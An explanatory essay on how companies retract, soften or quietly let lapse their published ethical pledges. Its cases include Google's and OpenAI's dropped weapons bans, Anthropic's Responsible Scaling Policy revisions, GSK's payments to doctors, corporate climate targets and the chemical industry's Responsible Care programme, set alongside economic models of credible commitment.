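# What happens when corporations retract their published ethical principles

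## What ethical pledges are and what counts as withdrawing one

An ethical pledge is a public statement by a company that it will or will not do something for ethical reasons, beyond what the law requires. A drugmaker may promise to stop paying doctors to speak about its products, or an oil company may promise to cut its emissions by a certain year. A promise to obey a legal pollution limit doesn't count, because the company would have to do that anyway. Some of the most closely read recent pledges come from AI developers, who have promised to keep their systems out of weapons or to withhold a model until they can make it safe.

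A company writes its own pledge and can usually rewrite it. When Google published its AI principles in 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how the company would be held to them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) graded six arrangements for governing AI and gave the lowest marks to the leading developers' voluntary promises. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its safety policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand reasons or impose a consequence. Climate pledges are in much the same position. Most countries have no equivalent for them of the accounting standards that govern financial reports, according to *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* by Tatlow (2026), who runs the data side of Net Zero Tracker, a project that records governments'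 and companies' climate targets.

Companies often publish pledges because of a scandal. Google's principles followed months of argument over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and dozens resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Pledges also help with hiring. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's safety policy made it socially acceptable for people who worry about AI to work there. Investors asked for many of the climate targets. Large fund managers joined an alliance that pressed companies to cut emissions, though EHS Today reports that the investment arms of JPMorgan Chase and State Street have since quit it.

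Companies also make pledges to influence regulation. A voluntary promise can persuade legislators to wait, or give them a model for legislation. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its policy would become an industry standard or inform AI law, and California, New York and the European Union now require AI developers to publish documents of that type. A company can lose any of these motives while its pledge remains published.

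### Four kinds of pledge

Pledges come in four kinds:

- A ban rules something out. Google wrote in 2018 that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.
- A dated target fixes a result and a year. The bank HSBC aimed for net zero emissions from its operations, travel and supply chain by 2030.
- An if-then commitment ties an action to a threshold. Anthropic undertook in 2023 to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards.
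- A statement of values names what the company cares about. Google also wrote in 2018 that AI should "be socially beneficial".

Ethical pledges differ most in what it takes to show that a company has broken one. A single contract can breach a ban, so arguments about bans tend to be about wording, such as what the "principal purpose" of a technology is. Some bans are weaker than they look because they leave the decision to the company's judgement. Google listed four areas it would stay out of, the first being technology likely to cause overall harm, but it added that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

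A dated target is hard to check before its year arrives unless the company publishes interim figures, and managers can move the date long before then. An if-then commitment may require nothing of the company for years. When a model nears the threshold, the company that wrote the commitment also decides whether the model has crossed it, and may honestly not know. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. The slower laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were out before the results.

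Statements of values are almost impossible to break, since almost any conduct fits some reading of "socially beneficial". Many corporate pledges are nearly as vague. Of 180 large multinationals with a heavy effect on nature, 79% had made some kind of biodiversity pledge, but only 13% had published commitments specific enough for an outsider to check, according to Oxford EARTH's *World's most influential companies make nature promises, but most lack accountability*.

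### Retraction, softening and lapse

A company retracts a pledge by removing it or declaring that it no longer applies. Tractor Supply, an American farm-goods retailer, retracted its climate pledges by announcing that it was withdrawing all its carbon goals.

A company softens a pledge when it keeps it in name but narrows its scope, weakens its wording or adds exceptions. Tatlow gives several examples. Volvo lowered its 2030 target from a 75% cut in emissions to a range of 65 to 75%, and called this an adjustment. The bank UBS "replaced" a 2025 target with one for 2035. Wells Fargo dropped its targets for value-chain emissions, which for a bank come mainly from the businesses it finances. HSBC changed its 2030 goal to a 40% cut and moved net zero to 2050.

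A pledge lapses when the company stops reporting on it or mentioning it without announcing its end. Lapses are the hardest withdrawals to see because the original words may still be online, but an outside register sometimes exposes them. The Irish Times (2025) reported that the Science Based Targets initiative, which vets corporate climate targets, removed 238 large companies from its register in 2024. Losing the staff who carry out a pledge can be an early sign that it will lapse. In April 2026 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre surveyed 85 people who had left or lost human rights jobs. Nearly 40% had worked inside companies, and most of those had left because their employer eliminated the position.

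Removing a pledge's text counts as a retraction rather than a lapse, even when the company doesn't announce it. In January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy without announcing it, as The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

OpenAI's removal of its military ban was arguably a softening too. The company kept a rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons, so someone who treats the whole policy as one promise about harm will see a narrower version of the same promise. Comparing individual commitments rather than whole documents resolves this ambiguity. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) did this for AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will test their most capable models for catastrophic risk and respond to the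 results. Zhu matched each commitment in one version with its counterpart in the next and judged whether the edit was a material change, meaning one that alters what the commitment requires, such as its scope, threshold, strength or the consequence it triggers. A commitment that the company moves from its binding rules to a list of recommendations counts as weakened, even if its wording stays the same. On this approach, OpenAI retracted its military ban and kept its weapons ban.

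### The main cases

Seven companies supply the main cases.

| Company | Industry | Promise | Year made | Year withdrawn or softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Technology | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | 2018 | 2025 (retracted) |
| OpenAI | Technology | No military use of its models | By 2023 | 2024 (retracted) |
| Anthropic | Technology | Pause AI development if safeguards fall behind | 2023 | 2026 (retracted) |
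| GSK | Pharmaceuticals | No payments to doctors for speaking about its medicines | 2013 | 2018 (softened) |
| Moderna | Pharmaceuticals | No enforcement of its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic | 2020 | 2022 (softened) |
| BP | Oil and gas | Cut emissions by at least 35% by 2030 | 2020 | 2023 (softened), 2025 (scaled back again) |
| Rio Tinto | Mining | Leave biodiversity around its mines better off | 2004 | 2016 (retracted) |

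Pledges do not always fit neatly into one kind. Moderna's was a ban that would expire when the pandemic ended, which somebody would have to declare. Rio Tinto's looks like a target, but Rio Tinto (2008) described the aim as ensuring that a region "ultimately benefits" from its presence, which sets no date. The company replaced this aim with a vaguer goal, according to Scientific American's *The Ecologists and the Mine*.

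The table includes no statements of values, because a company that finds "be socially beneficial" inconvenient has no need to delete it. In several of these retractions, the company replaced a rule with a value. Google's 2018 text ruled out technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that the new text has Google pursue due diligence to "align with" such principles, a reference the center calls almost meaningless.

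### Honest revision or retreat

Calling a change a retraction describes only what happened to the wording. People who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether the company behaved badly. A company may drop a promise because it designed the promise badly, because circumstances changed, or because keeping it became inconvenient. Most people would forgive the first two reasons more readily than the third, but all three look much alike from outside, and the company writes the explanation.

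Anthropic's 2026 revision is a good test because there is some evidence for each of the three readings. The old policy had a design flaw. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that reaching one of its thresholds would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Circumstances had also changed. Anthropic said that governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, and it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest standard of security against model theft is "currently not possible". The old policy was also inconvenient, since a company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals.

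The last two are hard to tell apart, because rivals' refusal to hold back is both a fact about the world and the reason the promise is difficult to keep. A defender can say that Anthropic learned something after 2023. A critic can answer that competition between AI companies was well known in 2023, that people predicted then that it would weaken the promise, and that a company shouldn't get credit for discovering what its critics had told it.

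Williams and Freund, who write for the research institute GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but came to support it because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow in practice. They also note that the old policy always had an escape clause, in a footnote, that let the company depart from the policy under stated conditions. Many readers still took the promise to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the policy later. But he holds that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that having made those promises still has consequences even if the company was right to change course.

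These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can be right to change a policy and still break its word by doing so.

Companies often answer the second question by saying that they had reserved the right to revise their pledges. Google announced its 2018 principles with "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and Anthropic calls its policy a living document. Such language plainly covers adjusting a threshold after better tests come along, but it is much less clear that a reader in 2018 or 2023 should have taken it to cover deleting the central promise. According to Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's staff often brushed off people who raised that possibility.

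Outsiders can check whether a company names the commitment it is giving up and explains how its reasons apply to that commitment. Anthropic did both for its main change. Google's 2025 announcement, *Responsible AI*, cited the spread of AI, global competition and a belief that democracies should lead in the technology. The last might be an argument for working on weapons, but Google did not make that argument, and the announcement does not mention the weapons ban.

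### The retractions nobody noticed

The cases in the table are known because the company announced the change or somebody compared two versions of a text, which nobody does for most companies. OpenAI's deletion went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept found it, Palazzolo wrote the following week in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. Google did not highlight the removal of its weapons ban either, though plenty of journalists spotted it, according to Bicheno (2025) in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*. Shell disclosed changes to its climate targets in small print on page 49 of a report.

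Zhu's study of twelve AI developers' published safety frameworks gives some idea of how often changes go unnoticed. In the eight revisions for which the developer published some account of its changes, Zhu counted 392 material changes, and a reader relying on that account could not have identified 64% of them. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the type of commitment counts as disclosure. Weakenings went unmentioned more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the percentages are approximate. Researchers, journalists and regulators read these frameworks closely, while promises in a mining company's sustainability report get much less attention.

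So the known cases overrepresent famous companies, and also deletions, since a missing sentence is easier to spot than a target lowered by a few points. The table contains no lapses, probably more because they are hard to catch than because they are rare. Kept pledges seldom make the news either. These seven cases can show how and why companies withdraw promises, but we can't use them to estimate what share of promises companies withdraw.

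## When dropping a pledge costs less than keeping it

Publishing an ethical pledge costs a company very little. Keeping it becomes expensive later, when a rival refuses to follow or a customer asks for something the company ruled out, and by then the company has already had some of the benefit. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment, the difficulty of giving others good reason to believe a promise one may later want to break.

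### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling's classic treatment of the problem, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), describes a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 doesn't help much, since the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and forfeits $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, including the forfeit. The seller, who can see the bet, must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

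The buyer's bet with a third person works because the buyer can't cancel it alone. Schelling noticed that the seller can get around it by finding the third person and offering a modest sum to release the buyer. A company that publishes a pledge on its own website has no third person, so it is more or less free to cancel the pledge alone. Outside consent, which requires someone other than management to agree to any change, would supply that third person.

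Schelling discusses promises separately in the essay because a promise has to convince the person who would suffer if it were broken. In his example, a kidnapper would like to let the victim go but fears that the victim will talk. Both want a binding promise of silence, but the victim may have no way to make one. The law partly solves this problem for companies. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and Schelling points out that few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

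Where the law won't enforce a pledge, a company can stake its reputation on it. Schelling thought this worked only if outsiders could see both the original commitment and what happened afterwards. He gives the example of the American agency running the Marshall Plan, which said in 1950 that it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked later whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan wasn't very believable.

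Loopholes do similar damage. Schelling made this point about threats, but it applies equally to a pledge with a generous escape clause. He also described how people back out of commitments without admitting it, by looking for a "rationalized reinterpretation" of what they originally said. That fairly describes much of the softening of corporate pledges, such as Volvo calling its lower emissions target an adjustment.

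### Hostages and good names

Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure their agreements. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business, where a hostage is anything valuable that a party would lose by backing out.

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) contains the full argument, which these made-up figures illustrate. A supplier must buy a machine for 10 that is useless for any other customer, and making the product then costs 30. The buyer will learn only later what the product is worth to them, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, they will cancel whenever the value is below the price, and the supplier must charge 50 to break even. If the buyer posts a bond of 10, which the supplier keeps on cancellation, the supplier can charge 40 and still break even. The buyer then cancels less often, and their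 average gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5, even after subtracting forfeited bonds.

A company might want its pledge to be hard to break. Recruits and regulators have reason to treat the company better if they can see that it would lose something by going back on its word.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) states that a hostage binds if it is worth more to the giver than the giver would gain by breaking trust. The holder need not value it at all, and Williamson saw an advantage in a hostage that the holder doesn't want. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally, and must send one purely as a sign of good faith, should send the ugly one, because her captors have less reason to invent a breach and keep her. Campaigners who stood to receive the fine for a broken pledge might also be tempted to invent a breach.

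A company that posts no bond can still lose its reputation. According to Raub, this can be enough to keep it honest if it expects to deal with the same people again, or if those people talk to one another, though it may fail when the company meets a "golden opportunity" to cheat. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that the firm's price must be far enough above the costs it could recover by quitting that the future profits it would lose outweigh what it gains by cheating. Good behaviour therefore has to earn a premium. If a pledge doesn't lead anyone to pay more, work more willingly or regulate more gently, the company's reputation doesn't depend on keeping it.

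### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was in effect a long trial of promises without penalties. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched it in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had sunk during the 1980s, partly because of an accident that killed thousands at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

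In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox looked at what members' factories did next. They used the emissions data that plants must report to the US government each year, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

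Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relies on firms that joined or left, and few did. Members may also have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported more carefully. The safe conclusion is that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress. Over the same decade, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and after 1990 it was the non-members whose progress accelerated.

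A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After trying to correct for differences between firms that join and firms that don't, it estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less might lead to more pollution because a member with a poor record could point to the same codes as everyone else. Once outsiders eased off, it had less reason to cut its pollution. They contrast this with the nuclear industry's safety institute, which had the US nuclear regulator behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

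Outside inspection alone doesn't seem to have made Responsible Care effective. King argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on coercive power from outside as well as impartial checks. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports no significant effect on accidents. One possible reason is that the original codes prescribed management practices rather than results, so a plant could perhaps satisfy an auditor without polluting less.

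Responsible Care is an imperfect guide to a single company's pledges. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to let the others do the work. When Google dropped its own weapons ban, it could not spread the consequences across an industry in this way.

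### A small model

These ideas fit into one line of algebra. The model here is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a pledge earns a company v a year for as long as people believe it, for example through easier hiring or friendlier regulators. Honouring it costs c a year, including any business the company turns away. If the company drops the pledge, someone notices with probability q. The company then loses v for good and, with probability p, also pays a one-off penalty F. If nobody notices at the time, nobody ever does, and the company keeps earning v. The company values next year's money at a fraction d of this year's, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) today, which is 10 if d is 0.9.

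Keeping the pledge is worth:

(v − c) / (1 − d)

Dropping it is worth:

(1 − q)v / (1 − d) − qpF

The company keeps the pledge if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives:

v − c ≥ (1 − q)v − (1 − d)qpF

Subtracting v from both sides and changing the signs leaves:

c ≤ q[v + (1 − d)pF]

The left side is what the company saves each year by dropping the pledge, and the right side is what it should expect to lose, with the penalty converted to a yearly amount. The table gives the highest yearly cost at which the company would keep the pledge when v is 10 and d is 0.9.

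| Chance that someone notices | No penalty | Penalty of 100, with a 50% chance of paying it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 |
| 30% | 3 | 4.5 |

In the weakest case, the limit is 3. The penalty raises it by 1.5, while making sure that someone notices raises it by 7. A penalty has little effect if the company expects nobody to find out.

Slow detection also helps the company. If outsiders take five years to notice, every limit in the table shrinks by about two fifths, because the company collects v in the meantime and discounts the later loss.

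A company may drop a pledge because the cost of keeping it, c, rises. A drugmaker's rivals may go on paying doctors after it has stopped, an oil company's shareholders may want more drilling, or a government may want an AI developer to allow a use the developer has banned. If the benefit of keeping the pledge, v, is between 8 and 12, the pledge is worth keeping at a cost of 8 but not at 12, unless there is a penalty for dropping it. The benefit can also fall, for example when the people who cared about the pledge lose interest or influence.

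Or the company may expect q to be low. Zhu's count of unannounced edits to AI safety frameworks suggests this is often reasonable. A low q makes softening a pledge particularly attractive. Take a pledge that costs 8 a year, where everyone would notice a retraction. The limit is 10, so the company won't retract. But suppose rewording the pledge would halve its cost, with only a 30% chance that anyone notices. The company would then save 4 a year for an expected loss of 3, so it would gain by rewording.

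The last weakness is a penalty near zero, which is likely where nobody has the standing or motive to sue. Responsible Care had both this problem and a low q in its early years.

### Conviction, staff and the risk of falling short

The model leaves out conviction. Thomas Hobbes, whom Williamson quotes, thought only two things could strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it and pride in being seen to keep it. He considered the second too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth. Still, some founders and executives presumably keep promises at a loss. Conviction can also lead a company to drop a pledge. Google justified its 2025 change partly by a belief that democracies should lead in AI.

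The model also fits staff poorly because it treats the loss of goodwill as a steady yearly amount. Employees who joined because of a pledge may leave all at once, and they are hard to win back. Staff are also more likely than outsiders to know that a pledge has changed, even if the company edits the page quietly.

A more awkward omission is that only a company that drops its pledge ever pays F in the model, so the penalty can only strengthen a pledge. In reality, a company can also be sued for missing a target it honestly tried to meet. Suppose it misses in a fraction m of years, with the same chance p of paying F each time. Keeping the pledge then costs an extra mpF a year. If everyone notices broken pledges, the threat of a penalty makes the company more likely to keep its promise only when m is below 1 − d, or 10% in the example. With a 30% chance of notice, the threshold is 3%. Above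 the threshold, a bigger penalty gives the company a reason to soften the pledge or drop it early.

Real hostages are usually modest, perhaps for this reason. Raub mentions contracts that make employees repay part of their training costs, normally not all, if they leave early. Lyon and Maxwell, in *Greenwash*, found a related effect in a model where activists can audit and punish companies that publicise only their good environmental news. More pressure from activists reduced this selective publicity, but it also led some firms to disclose less. Heavier penalties for broken pledges could likewise lead companies to promise less.

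## Pledges that rivals did not match: GSK and Anthropic

A pledge is harder to keep when competitors keep doing what the company has given up. The British drugmaker GSK (then called GlaxoSmithKline) and the AI developer Anthropic both gave this as a main reason for backing out of a unilateral pledge, one that binds a company whatever its rivals do. GSK stopped paying doctors to promote its medicines, then started again less than three years later. Anthropic promised not to build models that its safeguards couldn't contain, and dropped the promise without ever having paused development.

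### How GSK came to make its promise

In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges in the United States and to pay $3 billion, the largest health-care fraud settlement in the country's history, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The charges were that GSK had promoted the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin for unapproved uses and had failed to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia.

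GSK used paid speakers to help sell the drugs. Prosecutors alleged that it spent millions of dollars on doctors who spoke at or attended meetings, sometimes at lavish resorts, where unapproved uses of Wellbutrin were a routine topic. To promote Paxil for children and teenagers, it allegedly paid a speaker to address groups of doctors and covered the doctors' meals or spa treatments. The government also accused GSK in a civil claim of paying kickbacks to get doctors to prescribe nine of its drugs. GSK settled that claim with no finding of liability.

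GSK announced its pledge on 17 December 2013, while the Chinese authorities were investigating it for bribing doctors. The case ended in a $490 million fine, according to Pharmafile's *GSK explains decision to halt payments to doctors* (2016). Mintz's *GlaxoSmithKline Announces Further Limits on Payments to Physicians* (2013) reports that GSK's chief executive, Andrew Witty, denied any connection between the pledge and the investigation. Few outsiders seem to have believed him, and press reports linked the two for years.

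GSK (2013) promised to stop paying doctors and other health professionals to speak to prescribers about its products or the diseases those products treat. It also promised to stop paying individual doctors to attend medical conferences. It aimed to make both changes worldwide by the start of 2016. It would remove individual sales targets for its sales representatives in every country by early 2015.

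The promise had limits from the beginning. GSK said it would keep paying doctors for clinical research, advisory work and market research. It would also keep funding medical education, but through grants to independent bodies, which would choose the doctors who benefited.

GSK's speaker fees were small. In 2012 it paid £1.9 million to 1,517 health professionals based in Britain, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Side Effects* (2013). That is about £1,250 each, including advisory work that the pledge didn't cover. By ending the fees, GSK saved a little money but gave up influence over prescribers. How much that loss mattered depended on what its competitors did.

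When the policy took effect in January 2016, GSK believed that rivals would eventually have to copy it, Pharmafile reported. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the medical journal the BMJ, had also hoped they would. *GSK and paying doctors to speak on its behalf* (Cohen, 2014) quotes her praise for the pledge and her warning that there was "a long way to go" in freeing medicine from commercial influence.

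### Why GSK went back

On 2 October 2018 GSK announced that it would pay outside speakers again. PMLive's *GSK to reverse 'no KOLs' policy, admitting it has hit marketing* quotes GSK's reasons. No other company had taken the same approach. Rivals still paid doctors to present data and talk about their clinical experience, so doctors found GSK's educational programmes less compelling. GSK believed this had led to "a reduced understanding of our products" and was keeping new medicines from patients.

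GSK softened its pledge rather than retracting it, since part of the promise survived. It would pay speakers only for selected products, for two years after a product's approval and for a year after significant new data. It would also cover doctors' travel to its own meetings, except in the United States, and their registration fees for online congress sessions. It kept the ban on sponsoring doctors to attend conferences. Total payments would stay well below their old level, according to Bloomberg's *Glaxo Resumes Payments to Doctors That Were Halted After U.S. Probe*.

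GSK's explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the claim that doctors understood its products less well comes from GSK itself. A change of chief executive may also explain the timing. Emma Walmsley had replaced Witty in April 2017 and wanted better results from new medicines, whose marketing PMLive called lacklustre. The pledge may well have contributed to the weak marketing, but a new chief executive might have dropped it anyway.

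Witty said in 2013 that GSK must inform doctors "without any perception of conflict of interest". In 2018 GSK's chief medical officer, Kate Knobil, used the same words to defend the return of the payments.

Sudip Hazra, an investment analyst at Kepler Cheuvreux, told Bloomberg that the new payments came with many controls that had not existed before and could prove a very sound policy. But Godlee concluded in pharmaphorum's *Calls for 'Sunshine Act' as GSK pays doctors to promote drugs again* that "we can't rely on industry to do the right thing". She called for a British version of the US Sunshine Act, which makes drug companies' payments to doctors public.

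Genevieve Kanter, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, thought the reversal was understandable as a business decision. In BioPharma Dive's *Does Disclosure of Pharma Payments Harm Patient Trust in Doctors?* (2019), she described it as "a collective action problem", in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by not holding back. She suggested that policymakers might need to regulate the payments if they thought them a big enough problem, because no single firm has a reason to stop while the others continue.

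As an invented example, suppose two drugmakers compete for profits of 100 and paying speakers costs each company 10. If both pay or neither pays, they split the profits equally. If only one pays, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30. The table shows what each company earns after speaker costs.

| | Rival pays speakers | Rival doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays speakers | 40 | 60 |
| Company doesn't pay | 30 | 50 |

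Whatever the rival does, the company earns 10 more by paying. So both pay, and each earns 40. A company that stops alone earns only 30, but if a law makes both stop, each earns 50. A unilateral pledge makes sense here only if goodwill is worth more than 10 to the company, or if the pledge shames the rival into following. GSK seems to have counted on its rivals following.

Godlee's proposal would change these numbers only if publicity made the payments less useful. The American experience isn't very encouraging, since the United States already had its disclosure law in 2018, when GSK chose it and Japan as the first places to resume paying speakers. Disclosure may do other good, such as letting patients look up their own doctor, but it evidently didn't end the payments there.

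GSK's current policy, *Engaging with healthcare professionals*, still allows paid speakers for selected products in certain countries and still rules out sponsoring doctors to attend conferences. It gives no time limit on the speaker payments.

### What GSK owed anyway

GSK was already legally required to do some of what it promised in 2013. As part of the 2012 settlement, it had signed a *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with the US health department's Office of Inspector General, which ran until the end of 2017. The agreement barred GSK from rewarding or disciplining its American sales representatives, or their direct managers, according to how much they sold in their own territory.

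GSK had started doing this in the United States in 2011, under the name Patient First, so the agreement turned a voluntary programme into a duty. Until the agreement expired, GSK had to keep its restrictions on using individual sales figures unless the inspector general consented to a change.

In 2014 GSK paid $105 million in a second settlement, which resolved consumer-protection claims by 45 state attorneys general. The court judgment extended its obligation to keep Patient First until at least March 2019, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rosenblum and 44 Attorneys General Reach $105 Million Settlement*. Policy & Medicine's *GSK Settles for $105 Million Under State Consumer Protection Laws* (2014) gives the date as 1 March.

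The integrity agreement allowed speaker fees but regulated them in detail. GSK had to pay speakers at centrally set rates based on fair market value and cap annual payments. Speakers had to complete training, sign a written contract and use only materials that GSK had approved. Staff from outside the department concerned had to audit speaker events in person, 150 in the first reporting period and 75 in each later one. GSK therefore went well beyond its legal duties when it promised to stop paying speakers, whereas its promise on sales pay only extended an existing US obligation to the rest of the world.

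| Practice | US legal duty | GSK's 2013 promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying doctors to speak | Allowed, with set rates, caps and audits until the end of 2017 | None in any country from 2016 | Resumed in October 2018 for selected products |
| Paying sales staff on individual sales | Forbidden until March 2019 | No individual targets in any country from 2015 | Resumed in July 2019 for specialty medicines in the US, UK and Canada |

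GSK brought back individual sales targets soon after the duty ended. It announced the change on 23 May 2019, twelve weeks after the states' deadline (Hussain, 2019, *GSK to change incentives for sales representatives*). The targets applied to specialty medicines, including cancer drugs. Variable pay stayed at 25% of representatives' total pay, but it would now depend on individual sales, and GSK raised the maximum bonus (Bloomberg, 2019, *Glaxo Changes How It Pays Sales Reps as Drugmaker Bets on Cancer*). Few drugmakers had copied the sales-pay rule either.

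GSK said that specialty medicines needed a different kind of sales force and that the change would help it compete to recruit one. In 2013 it had reported that the American scheme was improving its dealings with customers and making them more satisfied.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the legal duty kept the sales-pay rule in place. GSK also kept the rule in Britain and Canada until 2019, perhaps because it wanted one system everywhere, although the American agreements didn't require that. Still, the American rule lasted eight years and was legally required for most of that time, while the voluntary ban on speaker fees lasted less than three. The ban was probably also more expensive, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

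### Anthropic's pause and its escape clause

Anthropic, which had no inspector general to consult, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and could revise it with only its own board's approval. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It required Anthropic to strengthen its protections against theft and misuse as its models became more capable, and to pause development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

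The policy's escape clause became much wider. The 2023 wording allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From the second version on, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund describe both versions and add that Anthropic promised to make a serious case to the US government for regulation if it ever used the wider clause.

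An exception for catastrophes had widened to cover ordinary competition. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists eleven notable changes for the October 2024 version, but not this one. After that change, the pledge to pause was hardly unilateral any more, because it depended on whether Anthropic judged its rivals careful enough.

### What version 3.0 changed

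Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic hopes all leading developers will adopt but won't commit to alone.

| Part of the policy | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards were inadequate | Dropped, except in two situations that depend on rivals |
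| Existing protections (ASL-3) | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by governments | Required for more capable models | Moved to industry-wide recommendations |
| Models that can automate AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold, with a similar case recommended to the industry |
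| Safeguards for future models | Set out two levels ahead | Set out one level ahead |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Included | Dropped |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Added |
| Risk Reports | None | Added, every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Added, with goals that are not binding |

The ASL-3 protections include software that screens conversations for dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model without that screening, and controls against theft. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them. It also keeps an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures.

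Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify proceeding. The reports cover the models it sells and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own share is small because other companies' models are just as dangerous. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report. Anthropic needs outside experts to review a report only if it covers a model that can dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has cut a lot from the published version.

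Anthropic retained two promises to delay. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. It also promises a serious effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

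If Anthropic has a highly capable model and one careless rival is close behind, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. In this situation, the one that worries Anthropic most, the policy requires openness but not delay. The two promises apply where Anthropic would lose little ground to its rivals by delaying.

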